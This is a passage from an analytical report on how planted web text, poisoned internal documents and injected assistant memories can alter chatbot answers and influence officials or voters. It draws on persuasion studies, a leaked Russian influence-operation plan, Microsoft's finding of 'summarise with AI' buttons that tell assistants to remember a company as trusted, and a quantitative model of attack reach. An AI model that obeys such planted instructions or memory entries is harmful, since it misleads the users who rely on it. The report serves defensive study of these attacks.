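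The comparison is between whole formats, so it can't show that the models had better arguments. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot conversation took seven turns and contained more than 600 words from the chatbot. An instruction to rely on facts, which had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. A poisoned claim could therefore affect readers differently depending on which assistant passes it on, even if they would give the same weight to the same words.

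### Receiving and accepting

A persuasive message works only if people both receive it and accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. Receiving corresponds to the first three factors in the chain (S, Q and A), and accepting corresponds to W. In a laboratory experiment, everyone in the persuasion group receives the message, so the results provide little evidence of how many people would receive it outside the laboratory.

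The researchers advertised conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms to see how hard it is to reach people this way. Even when they offered a dollar for taking part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 1 person in 100 has a conversation that raises their support by 20 percentage points, average support across all 100 rises by 0.2 points.

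Laboratory experiments can also exaggerate acceptance, because participants know they should pay attention. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how effective a video advertisement would be on YouTube compared with in their survey experiment. The median guess was that it would be 14 percent as effective on YouTube, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

Their cost comparison depends heavily on this discount. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and video advertising $100. But they assumed that advertising keeps only 1 percent of its effect outside the laboratory, which was the lowest guess, and that chatbots keep all of theirs. With the median guess of 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Claims that AI persuasion is cheaper than ordinary campaigning shouldn't rest on this calculation.

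An attacker who poisons a chatbot's answers doesn't need to recruit an audience, because people already use the chatbot for their own purposes. The attack's reach still depends on how often they raise the subject. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent.

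### Agents that act without a reader

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, can act on an answer without anyone reading it. Suppose the official's office drops any supplier whose risk of bankruptcy exceeds 60 percent. The official, who raised their estimate from 40 to 49 percent after reading the chatbot's, keeps the supplier. An agent that applies the rule directly to the chatbot's 70 percent cancels the contract. The agent doesn't discount the answer as the official did, so W is 1 instead of 0.3, and the planted claim has more than three times the effect.

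The research agents at Cornell Tech often put invented products and businesses into their reports. A person reading such a report might wonder why nobody else had heard of the company, but purchasing software that took the report as its instructions would try to place the order.

Some AI agents compare an answer with other evidence before acting, so the weight it gets depends on the model rather than a reader. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models and found no consistent preference between advice from people and advice from algorithms. An attacker who learned how one agent weighs its sources therefore couldn't assume that another would weigh them the same way.

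Models may also lack the human tendency to favour one's own opinion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), when a model could no longer see its first choice, advice against that choice affected its confidence more than twice as strongly as advice in favour. However, the model tended to keep its answer when its confidence was above a certain level. A planted claim might therefore easily change an agent's judgment when the agent is uncertain, but not when it is confident.

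*Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on the assurances of a scanning program, as people do with automated systems. It finds that the models defer to the scanner unevenly. One of the remedies it tests is to have the model commit to a verdict before it sees the scanner's, so that it can compare the two.

Developers can also require a person to approve an agent's actions, which restores some of the skepticism a human reader would apply. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who supervise automated systems often overlook problems the system hasn't flagged. The person approving a purchase may see only the supplier's name and the price, not the forum post that led the agent to choose that supplier.

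## How far an attacker can narrow the audience

An attacker can narrow the audience for poisoned answers by choosing a language, a subject, an organisation's files or a single user's assistant. The claim that poisoning can't be aimed rests on cases where the attacker plants text on the public web to influence one person. For example, this looks like a poor way to get one official to buy from a particular supplier, since the official may never ask a chatbot about suppliers and many strangers might. When the audience is narrowest, poisoning is hard to tell apart from approaching the person directly.

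### Approaching the person

A lobbyist decides whom to meet, finds out what that person cares about and can answer objections immediately. It is hard to measure how often this works, because lobbyists often approach officials who already lean towards their position, their opponents lobby too, and an official who votes as a lobbyist hoped may have planned to do so anyway. Researchers can avoid these problems by running experiments, but they usually have to study members of the public instead of ministers.

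Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested one of the lobbyist's supposed advantages, a message fitted to the person who receives it. In May 2024, they surveyed 3,681 Americans, about half of them on immigration and half on whether teachers' own politics belong in the classroom. Outside the control groups, OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

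- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs, which the survey had just collected
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that prompts people to find their own reasons to change

Most of these moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The motivational interview did worst and had no clear effect on views about immigration. Neither the tailored message nor the conversation detectably outperformed the generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personal information added very little, but in their experiments conversations did outperform single messages. Argyle and colleagues' conversations were short, which may explain the difference.

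The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more. If tailoring had increased an effect by a third, from 3 points to 4, the researchers might well have missed it. The generic message was also partly tailored, because GPT-4 argued against whichever side each participant was on, which a planted web page can't do.

The results are also weak evidence about lobbying itself. Argyle and colleagues point out that hard-to-obtain information or a personal bond with the recipient might still make a message more persuasive, and a good lobbyist has both. A participant paid $3 for a survey also has less reason to resist persuasion than a minister whose party has already taken a position.

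The findings suggest that when AI is used to write to named people, the wording matters less than who receives the message. A language model can easily write a different letter to every member of a parliament, but if the experiment is a fair guide, two letters (one for supporters of a bill and one for opponents) would persuade almost as well. Writing to people directly ensures that the message goes to the right ones. An attacker who poisons a public chatbot loses that certainty, and the ways of aiming a poisoned system are all attempts to regain some of it.

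### A language or a country

The easiest way for an attacker to narrow the audience is to choose the language of the planted text. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) describes a leak of 73 files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files contain plans to influence search results and chatbots' answers through imitation encyclopaedias, news outlets and think tanks.

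One planning document, dated 15 January, concerns Germany. According to Bloomberg, it lists 200,000 web pages as already created and sets monthly goals that include editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, which relays a report by the German news site T-Online, describes the pages as still in preparation and gives the monthly figure as 500 edited articles. The document doesn't name the websites, so outsiders can't easily check either version. It is safer to treat the 200,000 as a goal than as a count of existing pages.

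The leak itself is probably genuine. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes it is, and Bloomberg used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files' screenshots existed.

Outsiders can't train a commercial model directly, so "train" probably means LLM grooming. The goals also measure the operators' activity, not its effects. At 100 articles a month, the operators would edit at most 1,200 pages a year, or 0.6 percent of the total. Most of the site would presumably be ordinary reference text that makes the edited pages look trustworthy.

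The SDA had a similar plan for Armenia, dated less than two months before its election on 7 June 2026. The plan proposed a copy of Wikipedia whose editors would see which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own narratives there. The target was 5,000 visitors a day within three months, about five times the traffic VIGINUM measured on the Pravda network's sites in 2023. Bloomberg found three such copies, all registered in January. Their internet provider suspended them two days after the vote. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the subject of several false Russian stories, won decisively. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date.

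An attacker needs only a website and translation software to target a particular language. The choice of language can make a large difference, as the study of Latvia's election found when it compared answers in Russian and Latvian. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that smaller languages may be at particular risk because AI companies employ too few specialists who can read them.

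But an attacker can't target a country precisely by choosing a language. German text also reaches Austrians and Swiss, and it misses voters in Berlin who ask in Turkish. The Armenian sites that Bloomberg found had pages in Russian, so their possible readers included anyone who asked about Armenia in Russian, wherever they lived. The attacker still can't choose who is affected among the people who ask in a given language, so this is diffuse influence on a smaller public.

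The SDA planned to monitor 100 French opposition politicians and republish 30 to 40 of their posts every day. It aimed to spread what they were already posting, not to change their minds. An attacker can also choose whom a false story is about. According to one leaked chat, a social media story about a villa in France forced Pashinyan to deny it. If that is right, the SDA changed what one chosen person did without choosing who read the story. But the agency depends on Kremlin approval for its funding, so it has an obvious reason to claim successes.

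### A specialised topic

An attacker who writes about a narrow subject reaches the few people who ask about it. Questions about the safety record of a small pump manufacturer, for example, come mainly from its customers, competitors and inspectors. These people are much more likely to have a decision to make than people who ask about the war in Ukraine.

Narrow subjects are also easier to influence. Eugene Bagdasaryan, a computer scientist then at Cornell, had developed an attack that makes models more or less positive about a chosen topic. In *It doesn’t take much to make machine-learning algorithms go awry* (2025), which describes the chatbots of 2023, he expected poisoning to be much harder against an American president than against a little-known politician, because the internet already holds vast amounts of text about the president. Systems have changed a great deal since then, but the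 later findings on data voids are consistent with his expectation.

The attacker again needs no access beyond a place to publish. But a narrow topic may attract no questions at all, as the invented hot-dog ranking shows. An attacker also can't separate the inspector from everyone else who asks about the pump manufacturer. Some of those people know the subject well, and the manufacturer has good reason to check what chatbots write about it and to complain. The influence is still diffuse, but the difference from targeted influence starts to matter less when only a few dozen people ever ask.

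### An organisation's own documents

Many organisations now run assistants that search their internal files. A document planted in those files can affect only the people who use the assistant, and they may all do the same job.

The British Home Office has two AI tools for asylum cases, one that summarises an applicant's case and one that searches policy and country information. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that officials use them in every asylum decision. It found no quality checks on the text that the policy search tool generates, and the department's own experts had checked only 0.3 percent of the case summaries produced between April and July. The group criticises errors and doesn't allege that anyone tampered with the documents. But an altered answer in a system like this would reach people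 who decide asylum cases every day, whereas an attacker who targets a public chatbot can only hope that one of them asks it the relevant question.

To plant a document in a private collection, an attacker needs an insider, a break-in or some way of getting the organisation to file outside material. This is much harder than publishing a web page, and an attacker who manages it may also have simpler options, such as altering the organisation's records directly.

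The attacker still can't choose which employee asks, and the planted document competes with the organisation's genuine ones. In He's test on building regulations, planted answers usually failed to replace the correct ones. Poisoning a private collection is therefore targeted at the organisation but diffuse within it. That is enough for someone who wants to affect asylum decisions in general, but it wouldn't help them decide one applicant's case unless the planted document concerned that applicant.

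### One user's assistant

Many assistants have a memory that saves facts and preferences about a user for later conversations. If an attacker gets a false preference into one user's memory, the assistant's later answers to that user may change while everyone else's stay the same.

Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this for advertising. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Typically, a company's web page had a button to summarise the page with AI, and clicking it also instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

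Microsoft counted only attempts, and doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction or whether anyone bought anything as a result. It does report that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, could no longer be reproduced. Users can also review and delete their saved memories. Microsoft, which sells tools that detect these links, illustrates the danger with an invented story about a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after one forgotten click.

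An instruction in an assistant's memory is useful to an attacker because it can stay there until the target asks a relevant question. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each week that an official asks the assistant about suppliers. If nobody deletes the instruction for half a year, the chance that the official asks in that time is about 41 percent (1 − 0.98²⁶ = 0.41), assuming the weeks are independent. The attacker still depends on the click, on the assistant storing and following the instruction, and on the official believing the answer.

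Whether this influence is diffuse or targeted depends on how the link reaches the user. A button on a public web page affects whichever visitors click it, so the company doesn't know whose assistant's memory it has changed. Microsoft also saw some of these links arrive by email, and a sender who emails one to a chosen official is attempting targeted influence.

People with enough control over a model can also make it behave differently for some users only.

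### What precision costs

Attackers can choose, to some degree, whom a poisoned model affects. Those who can only publish on the public web have the least control, but even they can choose a language and a subject. The table compares the options with a direct approach.

| Route | Access needed | What others still decide | Reach | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct approach to a person | A meeting or an address | Whether the person listens and agrees | One person at a time | Targeted |
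| Text in one language | A website | Who asks, what they ask, whether the system uses the text | Up to millions | Diffuse |
| Text on a narrow topic | A website | Whether anyone asks, and who | Often very few | Diffuse, with a small audience |
| An organisation's documents | A way into its files | Which employees ask, how the system weighs the text | The system's users | Targeted at the organisation, diffuse within it |
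| Assistant memory, through a public button | A website with visitors | Who clicks, whether the assistant complies, what the user asks later | Visitors who click | Diffuse |
| Assistant memory, through a link sent to one person | An address | Whether the person clicks, whether the assistant complies, what the person asks later | One person per message | Targeted |

Precision can be written as a fraction:

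precision = intended people affected ÷ all people affected

In an invented example, an attacker wants to influence ten officials who are choosing a supplier of water pumps. A set of German articles about industrial safety changes the answers that 50,000 people receive, including one of the officials, so the precision is 1 in 50,000. A page about one pump manufacturer changes the answers that 20 people receive, including two of the officials, so the precision is 1 in 10. Links emailed to all ten officials change the answers for one of them and nobody else, so the precision is 1 in 1.

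An attacker needs no more access to publish the page about the manufacturer than to publish the general articles. The page reaches about 49,980 fewer readers, which matters to an attacker who also wants to change public opinion but not to one who cares only about the contract. To email the links, the attacker needs ten addresses, and any of the recipients might report the message. Microsoft found its 50 examples by looking at email traffic, so emailing links also leaves evidence where security teams already look.

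Language is a partial exception to the rule that targeting people more precisely requires more access or reduces reach. An attacker who wants to influence Russian speakers in Latvia excludes almost nobody they want to reach by writing in Russian, and machine translation makes this easy. The rule holds much better for individuals. An attacker who wants one particular person to receive an altered answer usually needs a way to contact that person, and could then make the argument directly. The advantage of poisoning the person's assistant over sending a letter is that the person may not realise anybody is trying to persuade them.

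### Officials who consult public chatbots

An attacker who can only publish on the web depends on officials asking chatbots about their work, which some do. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen members of the US Congress and their staff. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes, on long drives. Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes while he was working on a housing bill that later passed. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them. NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* describes Senator Angus King consulting Claude on his phone during a hearing with the energy secretary.

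None of these cases shows any sign that someone had planted material in the answers, or that an answer changed a vote. Still, if Flood had received false data about who was buying homes, it might have affected the details of the bill. King says he is wary of Claude's analysis, and Tuberville says he can't know whether the answers are fully correct, though he thinks they put him on the right path. But people aren't always good judges of how much weight they give such answers.

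Such reports could help an attacker a little by revealing which assistant somebody uses and sometimes what for. Congress has approved several chatbots for official work, and the House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which are in use. But millions of other people use the same products, and an approved version can behave differently from the public one. The House's Copilot declines to criticise parties or politicians, so it would be a poor way to spread smears about them. Other leaders disclose less. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that President Trump said he uses AI but wouldn't say how. In November 2026, Downing Street acknowledged that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the prime minister, but the government said it hadn't used the suggestions (*Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback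 on Speech Draft*, EconoTimes, 2026).

Critics in South Korea objected to the heads of two new agencies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecutions, attending cabinet meetings, because the agencies might have to investigate the government. On 21 October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung posted a reply he had received from Google's Gemini that rejected the objection as contrary to the law. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and published answers that supported them, and that one of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question." The newspaper Chosun Ilbo also asked Gemini and got the answer that the agency heads were not, in principle, among those who attend, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026).

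The order of events suggests that Lee did not rely on Gemini to make his decision. He had been calling for such officials to attend since January, and the head of the investigation agency had sat in on a cabinet meeting the day before the post. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong, not because he lacked the answer, and his office said he had only checked facts about the law. On that account, Gemini's answer did not affect his decision, but he used it to persuade others. An attacker who had poisoned the answer would have affected the public argument but not the decision. The contradictory replies also show how much would have depended on the question's wording, which no outsider could have known in advance.

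The best evidence of how an official actually uses a chatbot comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests for chatbot records to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many are still searching, and a few sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, provided his whole ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer also cites a finding that more than 40 percent of US public-sector employees used AI tools for work in 2025, so Spell is probably unusual mainly in having shared his records.

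In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data centre regulations proposed in another Georgia county and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including its standards for water and noise, and the city council passed it 3–0 less than three months later. One council member praised the work without knowing who had done it. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) adds that the city adopted an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT produced it from a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. Spell says a person reviews every ordinance, but that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing.

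Spell followed ChatGPT's advice on the wording of these rules almost entirely (a weight close to 1), but independently decided to regulate data centres and chose which county's rules to start from. A poisoned answer could have changed a fee or a noise limit far more easily than it could have changed whether Kingsland had an ordinance.

Mistakes got through without any attacker. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the text referred to a zoning district the city reportedly doesn't have. The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of the water fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

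## What can be predicted: one decision and a million answers

How predictable a poisoning attack is depends on whether the attacker is trying to predict what the system will answer, how many people the altered answers will affect, or whether a particular decision will change. The attacker can test the answers by asking the system, but has little information about the size of the audience and almost none about what one decision-maker is thinking. An attacker who had poisoned ChatGPT's answers about data centre rules, for example, might have known fairly well what it would write if asked, but could hardly have foreseen that a small city in Georgia would turn one of those answers into law.

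### Asking the system

A single test is weak evidence of how a chatbot will answer, because chatbots often answer the same question differently. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They asked each chatbot 200 questions that call for a list, repeating each question 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32 percent of the time.

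The number of tests an attacker needs depends on how far the leading item is ahead of the runner-up. In seven out of ten cases, the lead was at least 40 percentage points, and eight tests almost always identified the leader. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight tests identified the leader only about half the time, and 25 tests did so about three times in five. It is therefore hard for an attacker to check whether a planted product that has just caught up with its rival is in the lead.

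Rare alterations also take many tries to detect. If planted text alters 5 percent of the answers to a question, someone who asks 20 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one altered answer requires 59 tries, which is tedious but feasible for anyone with a computer.

Making sure that the test matches what users see is harder. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, but Perplexity never listed it. Questions the researchers had written themselves also got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, so an attacker who makes up test questions may overestimate how reliably the attack works. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the cited sources also vary when the same query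 is repeated. Of the sites that either of two runs cited, both runs cited about 30 percent on Gemini, 40 percent on OpenAI's SearchGPT and 50 percent on Perplexity.

The way a tester reaches a model also affects how consistent its answers are. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared chat websites with the programming interfaces (APIs) used to send questions in bulk. On one set of safety questions without web search, the chat version gave inconsistent answers 12.3 percent of the time and the API version 6.4 percent. With search on, the figures were 8.4 percent for chat and 12.8 percent for the API. Bulk testing is convenient, but it tests a slightly different product from the chat website. They did not test logged-in accounts, where an assistant's memory of the user could also change the answer.

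By asking the right product the same question enough times, an attacker can still estimate what share of the answers the planted text alters today. Poisoning is predictable in this respect, but the estimate holds only until somebody changes the system.

### What website owners can see

Outsiders can't see the full query distribution, but in 2026 Microsoft and Google began showing website owners a small part of it. *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a report that shows how often Copilot and Bing's AI summaries cite a site's pages, and a sample of the search phrases the AI used to find them. *Bing Webmaster Tools Sorts AI Search Queries Into Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Bing added a view that groups these phrases by topic and lists queries for which it cites other sites but not the owner's.

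Google followed in June with a report for a limited number of sites. The report counts how often a site's pages appear in AI answers, broken down by page, country, device and date (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). On 1 December, Google added the number of clicks. Site owners will also see the topics people were searching for, but not individual queries, which Google withholds for privacy because so many are unique (Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026).

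The operator of a propaganda site could therefore learn roughly how often its pages appear in Google's AI answers, and in which countries. Last month's count is a reasonable guide to next month's if nothing changes.

The counts still leave out most of what an attacker wants to know. Microsoft warns that its figures don't indicate what role a page played in an answer. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, counting citations would have exaggerated the Pravda network's success more than eightfold, because most answers that cited its sites didn't support the false claim. Someone who plants a comment on Reddit gets no report, because Reddit owns the site. Text that a model learned from in training produces no citation to count. According to Practical Ecommerce, OpenAI shares such figures for ChatGPT only with publishers that license their content to the company.

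### One official, three questions

No report tells an attacker whether a particular decision changed, so the attacker has to work out the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planted text alters 5 percent of a chatbot's answers on some topic, and that an official asks three questions about it. If the three answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them is altered is:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.14, or 14 percent

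The answers may not be independent. If the same planted page affects all three or none, the chance is only 5 percent. The true chance is probably between that and the figure for independent answers, and the attacker doesn't know where.

An altered answer also has to change the decision. In the earlier example, an official drops any supplier whose risk of bankruptcy exceeds 60 percent, and a poisoned chatbot puts the risk at 70. An official whose own estimate is 40 percent must give the chatbot a weight of more than 0.67 before dropping the supplier, because (60 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.67. One whose estimate is 55 percent must give it a weight of more than 0.33, which is ordinary for advice of this kind. Whether the false answer changes the decision therefore depends on how close the official already was to dropping the supplier, which the attacker can't see.

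If one altered answer in ten changes the decision (another invented number), the chance that three questions will change it is about 1.5 percent. Anyone who predicts that the attack will fail and the official will decide as before will therefore be right 98.5 percent of the time. Among a thousand such officials, the attacker could expect about 15 changed decisions, give or take 4 if the officials' answers are independent, but could not predict which officials would make them.

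The attacker may also be unable to identify afterwards who was affected. If the official drops the supplier, the reason may have been the chatbot's answer or the supplier's accounts.

### A million answers from one system

Large numbers seem to solve the problem. If a chatbot gives a million answers on the topic and planted text alters each with a probability of 5 percent, the expected number of altered answers is 50,000. If the answers are independent, the count has a standard deviation of only about 218:

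√(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218

The count would almost always fall between 49,500 and 50,500. Insurers forecast house fires with the same arithmetic.

But insurers know that earthquakes are different, since one earthquake damages every house in a city. A chatbot's users are all in the same city. They share one model, one search index and one set of filters, so a single change can move all their answers together. The variance of the count, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then:

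variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of answers, p is the probability that each is altered, and ρ is the correlation between any two answers. When ρ is 0, knowing whether one answer is altered doesn't help predict whether another is, and when ρ is 1, either all of them are altered or none are. The part before the bracket is the variance for independent answers. The bracket adjusts for correlation, which may be too small to notice in one pair but adds up because each answer is paired with 999,999 others.

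The table uses the same hypothetical figures of a million answers and a 5 percent rate. The last column shows how many independent answers would be equally hard to predict, relative to their number.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that a second answer is altered if a first one is | Standard deviation of the count | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 218 | 1,000,000 |
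| 0.0001 | 5.01% | 2,190 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 5.95% | 21,800 | 100 |
| 0.053 | 10% | 50,000 | 19 |

With a correlation of 0.01, learning that one answer was altered raises the probability that another was altered from 5 to 5.95 percent. Across a million answers, even this small correlation multiplies the standard deviation of the number altered by 100, to about 21,800, so the million are no easier to predict than a hundred independent answers. A bigger audience doesn't make prediction easier, because the standard deviation stays at about 44 percent of the expected number.

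Ordinary events can produce correlations like these. If a search engine's ranking changes so that planted text alters 2.8 percent of answers in half of all months and 7.2 percent in the other half, ρ is about 0.01. The bottom row describes a filter that is either on or off for the whole period, with equal probability. Planted text alters 10 percent of answers if the filter is off and none if it is on. The expected number is still 50,000, but the actual count will be close to either 100,000 or zero, so the forecast will miss by about 50,000 in both cases.

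Some attackers might prefer a filter that is either on or off for every answer. Suppose an operation needs at least 90,000 altered answers to achieve anything. If each of the million answers independently had a 5 percent chance of being altered, the operation would never reach that number. With the shared filter, it would succeed half the time. Sharing a system makes both complete failure and unusual success much more likely, without raising the average number of altered answers.

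Testing reduces this uncertainty. An attacker who finds today that 10 percent of answers are altered knows that the filter is off. The attacker can then predict today's count quite well, because ρ mostly describes what the attacker doesn't know about the shared system. But the attacker can't tell from the test when the filter will come on, and a company can change its system quickly, as Microsoft did with Bing after NPR's audit. A forecast for tomorrow is much more reliable than one for an election six months away.

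### When many people rely on the same system

Researchers call this dependence on a shared system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, this can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with the algorithm.

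In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, without a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if both ranked the candidates themselves.

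This model shows why an independent second opinion can be worth having even if it is less accurate than the first. An official who checks one chatbot's answer against another's gets that benefit only if the two don't make the same mistakes. The model doesn't show how far poisoning would spread, because it doesn't include an attack on the algorithm.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often systems fail together. It divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In an invented example, three chatbots each give altered answers to 5 percent of questions. If their failures were independent, all three would give altered answers to the same question 0.0125 percent of the time (0.05³). If this happens on 1 percent of questions instead, the ratio is 80, and checking all three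 protects the reader far less than it seems to.

Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on exactly the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different samples from the same source. Results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models adapted from a shared foundation model. The experiments were small and covered subjects like credit risk and celebrities' jewellery. For poisoning, they suggest that chatbots trained on Common Crawl could pick up the same planted claims, but that what each developer does afterwards also matters.

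More direct evidence comes from language models that answer the same questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. Dividing ten by the bracketed term in the variance formula shows that the copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies did no better. The correlation between models from different developers was 0.40, so ten such models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

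The best-known commercial models may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It also tested whether human forecasts on the site had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT's release. It detected no such shift, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters.

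It would be wrong to use 0.70 or 0.77 as ρ in the formula for a million answers. They measure whether models get the same questions wrong, while ρ covers everything that could raise or lower the number of altered answers at once. They also concern ordinary mistakes, and planted text may behave differently. Chatbots also disagree a good deal in their recommendations, as the Kambala example shows. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that estimates of monoculture can almost vanish if the analyst changes the assumption about how independent models would behave. For example, two unrelated models will both do badly on hard questions, and the analyst has to decide whether that counts as monoculture.

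A shared system also helps defenders, because a developer who finds a planted claim can remove it for every user at once. If a million people had each read the claim on a different website, someone would have to reach them separately. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes the related point that, in hiring, a shared system that combines several independent algorithms can do at least as well as separate ones.

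### When the rates are guesses

The calculations so far assume that the attacker knows the average rate. In practice, the attacker has to estimate each of the four factors in the chain (S, Q, A and W) and multiply them, so the errors multiply too.

Suppose the true value of each of the four factors probably lies between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate. If all four estimates are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If the errors are independent, they usually cancel in part, because some estimates are too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, four independent errors of equal size combine to √4 = 2 times one of them, so the estimated product is probably within a factor of 3² = 9 of the true value.

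For an attacker whose best guess is 1,000 changed decisions, the range is about 110 to 9,000 if the errors are independent. If all the errors run in the same direction, the true number could be as low as 12 or as high as 81,000. The narrower range might be good enough to decide whether a campaign is worth its cost, but the wider one includes both results too small to justify the money and results large enough to cause a national scandal.

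Errors can easily be in the same direction. Someone who relies on audits built around the propagandists' own stories will overestimate both how often people ask about those stories and how often the answers are altered. Other errors are in opposite directions, as with obscure topics, where answers are easier to alter and harder for readers to check, but fewer people ask.

Assuming an error of only a factor of 3 is also optimistic. The share of answers that repeated a false claim from the Pravda network was 5 percent in one test and 33.5 percent in another, a factor of nearly 7. The weight readers gave to political arguments from the same chatbot ranged from about 0.02 to 0.25, depending on how the chatbot made them. The number of people who will ask about a particular false story is much harder to guess, and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

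Most of the uncertainty in the product then comes from the least certain factor. If Q is known only to within a factor of 1,000 and the other three to within a factor of 3, the product is known to within a factor of about 1,300, assuming independent errors. Knowing the other three exactly would reduce this only to 1,000. So an attacker could spend years studying filters and persuasion and still have almost no idea how many decisions would change.

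The new reports for website owners matter because they count how often a page appeared in real answers, which covers survival, the questions people asked and exposure in one number. The owner still has to guess how often the page changed the answer and how much readers believed it. If each guess is accurate to within a factor of 3, the result is accurate to within a factor of about 5. The effect of next month's articles may therefore be fairly predictable for an attacker with a website and an established audience, but the effect of a new story on a new subject is not.

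### Goals that need no particular audience

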